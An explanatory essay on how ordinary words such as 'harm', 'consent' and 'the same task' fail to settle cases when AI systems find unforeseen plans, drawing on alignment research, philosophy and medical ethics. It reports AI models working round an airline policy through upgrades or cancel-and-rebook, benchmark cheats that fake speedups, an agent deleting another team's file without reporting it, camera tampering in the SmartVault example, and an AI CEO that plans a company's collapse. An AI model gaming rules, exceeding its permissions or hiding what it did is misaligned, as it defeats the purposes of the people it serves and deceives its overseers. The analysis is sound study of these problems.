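# When human instructions use concepts that do not fit the strategies AI finds

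## How an instruction can fail to settle a case

An AI system acts for a principal, the person or body whose instruction it carries out. Principals give instructions in ordinary words, such as to keep a diamond safe, to harm nobody, or to do "the same task" again tomorrow. This usually works, because the system does something close to what the principal had in mind. But when a system finds a plan that nobody had in mind, the principal may understand the plan fully and still be unable to say whether the words of the instruction cover it.

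Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have written about such plans for well over a decade. Philosophers of language and lawyers encountered the same difficulty long before. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper comparing alignment with legal interpretation, raises the lawyers' version, which is whether anyone can specify in advance, in natural language, how a decision-maker should act in a truly new situation.

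### What an instruction contains

A concept's extension is the set of things or situations it applies to. The extension of "dog" includes every past, present and future dog, and the extension of "the diamond is in the vault" is every situation in which the diamond is in the vault. People learn a concept from examples and corrections, not by inspecting its whole extension, and what they learn is enough to sort the cases that normally arise.

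An instruction can distinguish between plans only where its concepts do. Suppose a principal says "don't damage the diamond", and nothing in the way people use "damage" determines whether it includes replacing the stone's atoms one at a time with identical atoms. Then the instruction neither permits nor forbids the replacement. This is an unsettled case, one in which neither the meaning of a word nor the facts determine whether the word applies. The principal could add a definition, which may well help. "No atom may leave the stone" covers the replacement, but it also forbids polishing, and its own words will leave other cases unsettled.

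Instructions are also short, so the reader has to fill them in. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent to make a poster "more visually appealing" to a five-year-old. The requester pictures bold shapes and very little text, while the agent produces bright colors and cartoons. Both readings are legitimate. This requester has a picture in mind and can explain it in another message or two, but in an unsettled case the requester may have no such picture to explain.

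What the principal intended does not always settle the case. A general purpose can bear on a plan that nobody foresaw, but a principal cannot have intended a particular verdict on a plan that nobody had thought of. Intention is also easy to reconstruct after the event, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out. The paper proposes fixing the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. This keeps out hindsight but still leaves some cases unsettled, because a target set in words or examples covers only what those words or examples cover.

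### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, tells a story that makes the possible failures easier to separate. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a vast array of sensors and of actuators, the parts that move or switch things, which can work together in complicated ways to stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so the owner trains an AI system to do it.

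The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast this second model scores highest.

Some of the sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but the owner can judge the many others only by the forecast video. This is unreliable because the video ends with a diamond on the screen whether the plan stops the thief, replaces the diamond with a good fake, or tampers with the camera.

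The owner and the predictor may also have different ontologies, meaning the objects, properties and categories they use to model the world. The owner thinks in terms of diamonds, rooms and robbers, and might sort the diamond's possible locations into "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead record what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. Matching the two is easy in this toy example, because one can search the points for the diamond and check which of the owner's options contains its location. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about mismatches in which a person would not recognize the AI's internal categories as categories at all.

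### How a search leaves the familiar cases behind

The SmartVault's plans come from a procedure that many planning systems share in outline:

1. The principal words an instruction with a few situations in mind, say a thief at the door or a thief on the roof.
2. Developers turn the instruction into something a machine can score, for instance by training a model on human judgments of situations like those.
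3. The system generates candidate plans, including kinds that the principal would never have listed, and predicts where each one leads.
4. It ranks the plans by score. Unless the developers have built in a preference for familiar-looking plans, the ranking gives familiarity no weight.
5. It carries out the plan at the top, which may lie well outside the situations in step 1.

The ranking can even favor unfamiliar plans. According to the Alignment Forum article *edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring plan tends to be at an extreme of what is possible. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces. A system that maximizes the number of smiling faces can fit in more by making each one smaller, so it shrinks them as far as it can. Stuart Russell has observed more generally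 that maximizing one aspect of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value.

A simple fix may only replace one extreme behavior with another. In another of the article's examples, someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron, and the agent floods the workplace. The person adds a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to move the rest. The person then says four buckets are enough and gives no credit for more. The agent keeps refilling the cauldron anyway, because doing so raises the probability that it is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

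These are thought experiments about agents that push a fixed score as high as it will go, and the article presents the problem as a hypothesis. A system that imitates what people usually do, or that stops at the first acceptable plan, should be much less likely to choose a strange plan, though a strange plan could still count as acceptable. This section needs only the weaker claim that a wider search finds more plans the principal did not picture, and that the principal's words will not clearly apply to a few of them.

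If the system is better at the task than the principal is, the principal probably can't list the possible plans in advance and rule on each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. An observer could be confident about the outcome while being unsure how the machine would get there. That uncertainty is harmless in chess because the rules define exactly which positions are checkmate, however the machine reaches them, but no such rules define "safe" or "harm".

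### Four failures

If the SmartVault carries out a plan and the owner is unhappy with the result, at least four things could have gone wrong.

The AI may not have learned the concept. Suppose the diamond sat on its pedestal under a lamp in every training video, and the system learned something like "an object sparkles on the pedestal". It would then count a piece of cut glass as the diamond. The owner's word clearly excludes glass, and more varied training examples would probably fix the mistake.

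The concept may apply clearly while the owner cannot see the facts. Christiano and colleagues wrote their report about this failure. In their example, a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it. Anyone standing in the room could see that "The diamond is in the vault" is false. The predictor must in some sense carry this information, since it correctly forecast what a tampered camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained model to report the information it has about a situation rather than what a human would believe about it. The three researchers stress that the facts at stake are not philosophically difficult. People know what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in the room.

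Suppose a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. The camera works, and the owner can count the grains. All of the diamond's carbon is in the vault, but whether the diamond is there remains unsettled even when all the facts are known. One person will say that the diamond no longer exists and another that it is there in pieces, and neither can show that the other has missed a fact or misused English. A footnote in the ELK report contrasts a similar but slower case with an ordinary theft. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a central example of undetectable robbery, while replacing its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years is a non-central example. The report deliberately sets such borderline cases aside and looks only for answers that are unambiguously wrong.

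In the remaining failure, the concept still applies but no longer matches what the principal cared about. For example, the system might seal the vault so thoroughly that nobody, including the owner, can ever open it again. On any reading of the words, the diamond is in the vault, whole and safe from thieves, but the owner wanted to wear it or sell it and can no longer do either. Russell's observation leads to a larger-scale example in *edge instantiation*, where optimizing for as much human safety as possible would drive human freedom to zero.

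The discussion below concerns cases that an instruction does not settle. It also covers cases where applying a word no longer serves the word's purpose, because people who have to rule on an unsettled case usually ask what the word was for. Diamond dust is worthless to a jeweler, but a manufacturer who bought the stone to make abrasives would regard the dust as the diamond in a more convenient form.

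People often mistake an untaught concept or a hidden fact for an unsettled case, since all three leave an owner with an unwelcome result. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would help. Better examples help a system that has not learned the concept, and better sensors or honest reports help an owner who cannot see the facts. Neither would settle the dust case. The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made much the same distinction for judges. In their terms, a judge faces a gap of knowledge when a case cannot be classified because some of the facts are missing, and a gap of recognition when it cannot be classified because the concept is too indeterminate. Courts deal with missing facts through legal presumptions, whereas an indeterminate concept needs to be redefined.

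*Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006), whose title means "gaps of knowledge and gaps of recognition", objects to this distinction. Alchourrón and Bulygin also believed that vagueness is only a kind of ignorance. If it is, the paper argues, both gaps are gaps in what somebody knows, and there is no longer a good reason to distinguish them. The same objection threatens the idea of an unsettled case. If "diamond" has a hidden boundary that runs between the stone and the dust, then the owner's question has an answer that the owner doesn't know.

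One test of a real AI system showed both how the meaning of a word can be arguable and how following an instruction can defeat its purpose. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 through simulated customer service for an airline whose policy prohibited modifying basic economy bookings. When distressed customers asked for different dates, the model sometimes canceled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The word doesn't clearly settle whether that was allowed. A traveler would probably say that the flight had changed, while a ticket clerk might say that one sale had ended and another had begun. The model also found a way to change flights that didn't depend on a disputed word. Customers could upgrade their cabin, and the airline allowed flight changes in the higher cabins, so the model upgraded the booking first and then changed the flight. Each step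 complied with the policy, but together they produced the outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

Anthropic then reworded the policy to say that the intent was to prevent any path to modification, and the behavior stopped. This is encouraging, because it suggests that the model follows a clear statement of purpose well. But the testers wrote the new wording after seeing the loopholes, and a principal cannot do that for a plan nobody has thought of yet.

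### Vagueness, open texture and conflict between rules

The most familiar way a word can leave a case open is by being vague. The *Vagueness* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 centimeters in height. There is no absolute answer to whether to call him tall. Vague words have doubtful cases in everyday use, spread along a scale, and they give rise to an old paradox, which Mahtani (2018) sets out in *Vagueness*. A million grains of sand, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, and repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The atom-by-atom theft has the same structure, with atoms in place of grains.

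Open texture, a notion the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, is the possibility that any empirical concept, however clear so far, will meet a case its use has not provided for. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* holds of *a*. Their everyday example, taken from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". For most of history, the same woman produced the ovum, carried the fetus and (adoption aside) reared the child, so it was clear who the mother was. Reproductive technology can divide these roles among three women. In Blackburn's view, it is then fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to deciding it.

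A careful principal can sharpen "tall" beforehand by agreeing that it means 1.835 meters or more, but nobody knew which cases "mother" would fail to settle until they arose. Shapiro and Roberts observe that the word is easy to repair once such a case has arrived: a community can rule on it, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". They also observe that open texture often shows up when something speakers had presupposed stops being true, for instance that the three roles go together. This matters for AI systems that search for plans, because a search does not inherently keep together properties that have always gone together, and it will separate them where doing so raises the score.

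Philosophers dispute how far open texture reaches. Many hold that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", refer to a property, and that nature has already fixed which things have it, so science can discover the answer in any new case. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view. If it is right, some cases that seem unsettled are ones where we are only missing facts. "Diamond" could be such a word, but "safe" and "theft" are much less likely to be.

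Two clear rules can also conflict. Suppose a babysitter is told to let the child sleep until four and to give the child medicine at three. At three o'clock the babysitter has to break one of these instructions, and the parents didn't say which takes priority. Both instructions clearly apply, so this is not an unsettled case in the sense defined above. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such conflicts, and choices that stated principles leave to discretion, as a basic feature of any attempt to align AI by principles.

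### Four views of what follows

Writers who accept that AI systems will run into unfamiliar cases disagree about how to handle them. On the translation view, the principal's words already have right answers in the new cases, and the task is ontology identification, which means finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the concepts used to state a human goal. On the convergence view, capable AI systems will come to share human concepts, so much of this translation will happen without special effort. On the decision view, some new cases have no existing answer, and someone with the authority to decide them must do so. On the restraint view, an AI system should keep to plans where the words clearly apply and avoid others.

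## Harm, consent and "the same task" under new means

The four views give different advice about what to do when people have to apply an ordinary word to an unfamiliar plan, and comparing them requires specific examples. Harm, consent and "the same task" appear in many instructions, and people apply all three every day without much argument. Each becomes harder to apply when a system reaches its goal in a way people have never had to consider.

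### Harm and its baseline

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into something a machine can calculate.

To apply the definition, one has to say what the agent would have done instead. Doing nothing is often an odd comparison, so Richens and colleagues compare the action with a chosen default action. They would compare a medicine with a placebo to measure the harm it does, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

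The calculation uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on its causes. With such a model one can work out what would have happened under the default action, given everything known about what did happen. Let *a* be the action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *ā* the default action. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

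where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. Wherever the default would have left the person better off, the difference counts as harm. Wherever it would have left her worse off, the harm is zero and the difference goes into a separate sum for benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

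Two treatments show why the separation matters. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. A system that has learned only from survival rates cannot tell the treatments apart. But half the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the second has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, while the first has no expected harm and an expected benefit of 0.3. Doctors prefer the first. A system that is indifferent between them fails because it was never taught the concept of harm. Richens and colleagues propose multiplying the harm by an adjustable weight and subtracting it from the utility.

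The definition also works for plans that nobody foresaw. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade she didn't know about that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the clever trade never harms Alice, because she always ends up with $10 more. Multiplying by 20 raises her average return to $2,000 and harms her only when the return is below zero, which happens about 16 percent of the time and means she owes money on top of losing her $80. Cancelling leaves her worse off about 58 percent of the time, even though it looks cautious. These results all follow once everyone accepts leaving the investment alone as the baseline.

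*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm a little differently. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes the utility of the outcome to be lower than a default utility. The default here is a level of welfare, not an action, and the definition relies more on causation, which it needs for cases like this one. A military drone has to choose whether to bomb a camp. Two camps lie close together, one of refugees and the other of rebels who are about to kill every refugee. The drone bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise implies that the drone did them no harm, which hardly anyone would accept.

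Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a more careful test of causation. They change the event, hold fixed some things that actually happened, and check whether the outcome changes. If the bomb is taken away and the rebels still kill nobody, as actually happened, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues also have a version of their measure for such cases. Everyone agrees on how the word applies here, and the problem is a crude definition, so a drone that reasoned from the simple comparison would have failed to learn the concept.

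People may disagree about whether the next plan causes harm. A hospital asks an AI system to reduce the cost of looking after heart patients at home without harming anyone. Nurses have visited Ana, one of the patients, every week for years, although the hospital never promised her this. The system replaces the visits with a bracelet that takes readings and adjusts her medicine automatically. On an invented welfare scale from 0 to 100, Ana would be at 40 with no care, 55 with the bracelet and 70 with the visits.

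| Baseline | Welfare on the baseline | Welfare with the bracelet | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 40 | 55 | 0 | 15 |
| Weekly visits | 70 | 55 | 15 | 0 |

The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the same two verdicts, one with the default utility set at 40 and the other with it set at 70. The hospital and Ana can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the bracelet harmed her. If the way people use "harm" doesn't determine a single baseline, the case is unsettled.

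The visits seem to be the right baseline if Ana was entitled to them, because she had them and lost them. This is less clear if they were a favor. Someone who drives a neighbor to town every Saturday for years and then stops has left the neighbor worse off, but most people would hesitate to call that harm. The hospital's visits are somewhere between an entitlement and a favor.

A third possible baseline is the best plan the system could have chosen. If the system also found a plan that would have put Ana at 90, the bracelet falls 35 points short. This baseline works poorly when a system searches widely, because the more plans the system finds, the higher the best one is likely to score, and the more of its ordinary, useful actions count as harm.

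Beckers and colleagues describe a realistic dispute of this sort. A self-driving car comes upon a stationary car on a highway and will hit it in 8 seconds. Bob, the self-driving car's driver, would be allowed 10 seconds to react to an alert. Without alerting him, the car steers into the safety fence, and he is injured. He is still better off than he would have been in a collision, which would have hurt both drivers much more severely. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. A good enough simulation might establish whether he could have done so, but no simulation will settle whether the car should have given him the chance, which would make "Bob takes over" the baseline for comparison.

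The same paper gives the example of an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumor. The patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the comparison should be with other results that the policy could have produced.

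Beckers and colleagues regard this openness about the default as a feature of their definition. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending his life, we can describe their disagreement exactly, as one over the default. This is useful, but it doesn't help someone who wrote "harm nobody" without naming a default, and few people who write such instructions would think to name one. The paper argues that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack people's informal understanding of harm. Language models have since learned a good deal of informal usage from human writing, but that usage doesn't settle Ana's case.

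The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved concepts. A hospital could follow him by telling the system to let nobody's welfare fall below 50. The bracelet would satisfy this rule, and nobody would have to choose a baseline. But the rule would also allow a plan that lowers a patient's welfare from 90 to 51, and she would certainly say that the hospital had harmed her. The rule is easier to apply than the concept of harm, partly because it leaves out something people care about.

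### When the plan decides who exists

In Ana's case there were too many comparisons to choose from. In some cases there is none.

A fertility clinic asks an AI system to cut its costs without harming any child. To even out the workload, the system moves one couple's treatment from March to April. The couple have a son, Ben, who has a heart condition and whose welfare is 55. If they had been treated in March, a different egg and sperm would have met, and they would have had a different child, whose welfare would have been 70 on the same scale.

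To find out whether the plan harmed Ben, we subtract his welfare under the plan from the welfare he would have had if the appointment had stayed in March. But Ben would not have existed in that case, so U(ā, x, y′) has no value for him. If we set it to zero, on the theory that not existing is worth nothing to a person, the harm is max{0, 0 − 55} = 0, and no plan can harm a child it brings into existence as long as the child's life is worth living. If we instead use the other child's welfare of 70, the harm is 15, but Ben has not lost 15 points, and the other child does not exist and so cannot complain.

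A default utility need not be the welfare of anyone in particular, so the clinic could decide that a child's welfare should be at least 60. Ben is below that line. But under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the plan harms Ben only if it caused him to be below the line, and he would not have been above it without the plan either.

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and philosophers have argued over it since the 1980s. Someone who holds firmly to the counterfactual definition can say that nobody harmed Ben. The word then applies clearly but no longer serves its purpose, because the clinic surely wanted the system to avoid choosing the sicker child just to make scheduling easier. Someone who doesn't hold firmly to any definition will probably find the case unsettled. Either way, better sensors and more training examples would not help the clinic. The problem also arises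 outside fertility treatment, because any plan that changes when large numbers of people travel, work or meet will change which children they have.

### Consent and a system that knows the person

A person's consent is usually valid only if she is capable of making the decision, receives the relevant information, understands it, and agrees voluntarily. Her agreement is voluntary if nobody has forced, threatened or manipulated her into it.

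Suppose a hospital wants volunteers for a drug trial and tells an AI system to enroll only patients who consent. The system has access to each patient's messages and records. For each patient, it drafts several thousand accurate descriptions of the trial, predicts how that patient would react to each, and sends the one most likely to produce a yes. Maria's letter begins by introducing the trial nurse, who comes from Maria's home town. It arrives on the evening after a visit from her sister, when the system predicts she will be in a generous mood. The letter lists every risk. Maria reads it twice, answers ten questions about the trial correctly and signs.

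The first two conditions are clearly met, perhaps better than in most hospitals. Nobody lied to Maria or threatened her either. A good doctor also thinks about how to word things for a particular patient and when to raise them, which people call tact.

But suppose the system could choose between two honest letters, and that 19 in 20 patients like Maria sign after reading one, while 19 in 20 refuse after reading the other. Her answer then depends far more on which letter the system chooses than on anything she thinks about while reading it. No doctor has ever had that much control by honest means. People learned to tell persuasion from manipulation when control on that scale nearly always required a lie, a threat or someone desperate, and Maria's letter involves none of these. So whether she agreed voluntarily looks like an unsettled question, and a fairly pure example of open texture. A less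 powerful system would raise a milder form of the same question.

If the letter had left out a serious risk, the information condition would fail and Maria's signature would clearly not count as consent. If the hospital's managers did not know that the system was choosing letters in this way, an honest report from the system would help by giving them the fact they lacked. Telling Maria that the system picked this letter because she was likely to say yes to it would also help. Many people would feel better about her signature if she still gave it, but a system this capable could also work out which wording of the disclosure was most likely to get her to agree. The hospital could require the same letter for everyone. That would stop the practice, but it would also stop the system from writing plainer versions for patients who read poorly and would not otherwise understand what they were signing.

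A second case comes from a real proposal in medical ethics. When an unconscious patient needs a decision, doctors would like to follow an advance directive, the instructions the patient wrote down beforehand. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, points out that most people write nothing and that the directives that do exist often fail to address the situation that has arisen, which is how instructions generally fail. The decision then passes to a surrogate, usually a relative, who must make a "substituted judgment" about what the patient would have chosen. The main alternative is to decide by the patient's best interests.

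A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that relatives wrongly predict a patient's wishes in about a third of cases. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore formally proposed a statistical predictor, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces back to 2007. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. The predictor would then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that such a prediction fails to respect the patient's autonomy, because she would not herself give her age, race or income as a reason for refusing a ventilator.

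Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) answered this objection with a more personal design in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed further training a large language model on material from the individual patient, which could include her messages or social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later paper in which the proposers respond to every published criticism they knew of, compares the result to a "digital psychological twin". Nobody has yet used such a predictor in the form they describe, so the argument is about what it would mean if it worked.

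The predictor's output clearly does not meet the usual conditions for consent, because the patient has not been informed about this treatment, understood it or agreed to it. Its proposers don't claim otherwise. They offer the predictor as an aid to substituted judgment, which exists because consent is impossible. An AI system that had to follow the instruction "never treat anyone without consent" literally would apply the word correctly but defeat the purpose of requiring consent, since it would leave every unconscious patient untreated.

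It is less settled how to apply a more sensible instruction, such as "treat only with the consent of the patient or of someone entitled to speak for the patient". Until now, when a patient couldn't speak for herself, doctors relied on a document she had written or a person who knew her. A document contains her own words but can't be adapted to new circumstances. A relative can take new circumstances into account, accept responsibility for the decision and explain it to a doctor. The predictor is built from the patient's own words and can adjust to new circumstances, but it can't take responsibility for anything. It has only some of the features that made people trust each of the older sources, much as reproductive technology split up the roles that used to make one woman the mother.

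*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. If the counterfactual question has an answer, we are missing only facts, and a model trained on ten years of a patient's letters may well predict that answer better than her brother can. Better prediction would not settle whether the normative claim is true, however accurate it became.

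Maria's case suggests that the counterfactual question may also lack an answer. If she would have signed after reading one honest letter but refused after reading another, then what she would have decided depends on which letter she would have read. A prediction that she would have agreed could be right for one letter and wrong for the other.

The replies to Earp and colleagues differ over whether personalizing the predictor was the right step. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* ("P4" is short for the personalized predictor) proposes a different AI tool to predict what patients want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* would use digital tools to help people make their own choices where they still can. The second suggestion should appeal to anyone worried about unsettled cases, since a patient who chooses leaves less for others to interpret, but it can't help someone who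 is already unconscious and left no record of their wishes. Earp and colleagues concede that some of the criticisms have weight but argue that none is a reason to stop developing the predictor.

### "The same task" for airlines and chips

People also tell AI systems to do "the same thing" faster, more cheaply or for another customer, and there are documented cases of this.

In the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a customer's cabin so that a barred flight change became an allowed one. Anthropic described this differently in two documents from November 2025. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, presented it as a loophole and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called it "insightful (and legitimate)" and said the test scored it as a failure only because its designers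 had not anticipated it. The announcement added that in other contexts such a move could count as reward hacking, which means gaming the rules or the objective in a way nobody intended.

The two descriptions reflect a real question about what the airline's rule was for, although marketing could also explain the difference. Airlines generally make cheap tickets unchangeable so that people who want flexibility will pay more for it. The model noted in its reasoning that the upgrade would cost the customer more money. If he pays the higher fare and keeps the better seat, the airline has sold him flexibility at its usual price, and the rule has served its purpose. The system card also mentions an optional step where the model moves the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flight. If the airline refunds the difference, he ends up with a basic ticket on a new date at no extra cost,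 which looks very much like the modification the airline had ruled out.

The upgrade without the downgrade is arguably not a failure. If the model also downgrades, it follows the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose. Whether the model's other method, cancelling and rebooking, counts as a failure is unsettled.

The test designers had expected a flat refusal. After Anthropic corrected the airline test for its loopholes and several other faults, the model's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent. The score of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70 to 77.4 percent. The other corrections account for part of the gain, but it still suggests that a low score may not mean disobedience. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports similar problems in the older benchmark from which this test descends, where 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer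 keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions.

Code-speed benchmarks give a clearer example because they define "the same" exactly. A kernel is a small low-level program that does mathematics on a graphics chip. KernelBench, from Stanford researchers, tests whether a model can write a faster version of a working program with the same input-output behavior. The evaluation group METR reviewed these tasks before using them and removed 45 of the 250 in the first three levels. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) lists the kinds of task its filters caught, including tasks that reduce algebraically to a constant, such as mean(softmax(x)).

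The softmax function turns a list of *n* numbers into *n* positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that ignores its input and prints 1/*n* has the same input-output behavior as the original, as the instruction requires, and does almost no work. METR found this by examining the tasks, so it is evidence about what the instruction permits, not a record of a model using this shortcut.

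Printing 1/*n* is clearly the same task by the benchmark's definition, and a programmer who noticed the shortcut in real code would deserve thanks. But the people who built the benchmark wanted to know how well models write fast kernels, and the answer is worthless for that purpose. We can see that "same" applies here but no longer captures what they cared about, without first settling what the word means.

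Other tasks on the list look similar but are quite different. Some had outputs that always lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The benchmark accepted any answer within 0.01 of the correct one, so a program that always printed zero would pass, even though it would violate the instruction to have the same input-output behavior. Another task computed relu(x − 2), a function that returns zero whenever x is below 2. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, as they usually do in the benchmark, about 98 percent of them are below 2, so a program that always printed zero would seldom be wrong.

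Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that the benchmark's creators kept some of the tasks METR had flagged, because the odd operations reflected normal practice or brought out an interesting edge case. They repaired others, including one that applied softmax after averaging everything down to a single number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the program produced only ones. Both groups of specialists understood the mathematics, but they disagreed about which tasks were acceptable.

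### Plain cheating

The same Stanford post also lists behavior that nobody would defend. In one common trick, a model writes a program that does nothing, and the test reads the answer from memory where the original program has just left it. METR threw out a suspiciously fast result that it thought had this cause. In another trick, the model exploits the way the test measures time, so that the clock stops before the work has finished. Neither trick fits the words "write a faster version", and this is clear without considering the benchmark's purpose.

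Whether a line of code counts as cheating depends on the instructions. Stanford's list of cheats includes calling a ready-made library function instead of writing new low-level code. METR's agent was allowed to use PyTorch, a standard library of that sort, and a fifth of its best solutions used neither of the two lower-level languages available to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition: a model cheats when it goes outside the scope the testers set or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Such cheating fits one of the four failures only if the model has never learned what the rule means. Otherwise the model knows the concept, can see the facts, and breaks the rule even though the word clearly applies.

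Rates of cheating vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, this share was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

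Faisal also describes one of the scenarios, in which someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent does so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, and finishes without reporting it. A human assistant who did the same would be told that the file was not theirs to delete, and would probably not reply that "free up space" was ambiguous. Tests like this measure whether an agent respects limits that people already recognize. A score near zero is very good news on that point, but it doesn't show what the same agent would do with mean(softmax(x)), where an agent that respects every limit still gives the benchmark's makers nothing they wanted.

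### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that raised a similar complaint about their whole profession (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

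The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They explain that the two used to go together because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified those ideas until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can produce the proof without any of this happening.

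A correct proof of a conjecture solves it, whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so the word "solve" still applies. But solving a conjecture no longer brings with it the understanding people wanted. This resembles the constant kernel, on a much larger scale. For centuries nobody had a reason to ask for understanding separately, because there was hardly any way to get a proof without it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, and as a valid proof, has kept changing. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If Nguyen is right, a funder who replaced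 "solve this problem" with "advance our understanding of it" would describe the purpose more accurately, but the meaning of "understanding" is less settled than that of "solve". I doubt that current usage decides whether a proof adds to our understanding when a machine has checked it and twenty specialists can each follow only part of it.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts the distinction too and directs the complaint at mathematicians. Universities and journals have long rewarded people for publishing many papers. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In his view, AI companies took a proxy the profession was already using and optimized for it much further than people could.

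### The chief executive and the teddy bears

Most of the cases so far involve a single troublesome word, but Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, devised a story in which two things go wrong together. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximize the value of its stock, using examples of good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. Armstrong assumes that the system avoids the obvious disasters, such as hacking the stock ticker.

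The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. As the AI had planned from the start, the public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears are excellent listeners and social media managers, and owning one brings great prestige.

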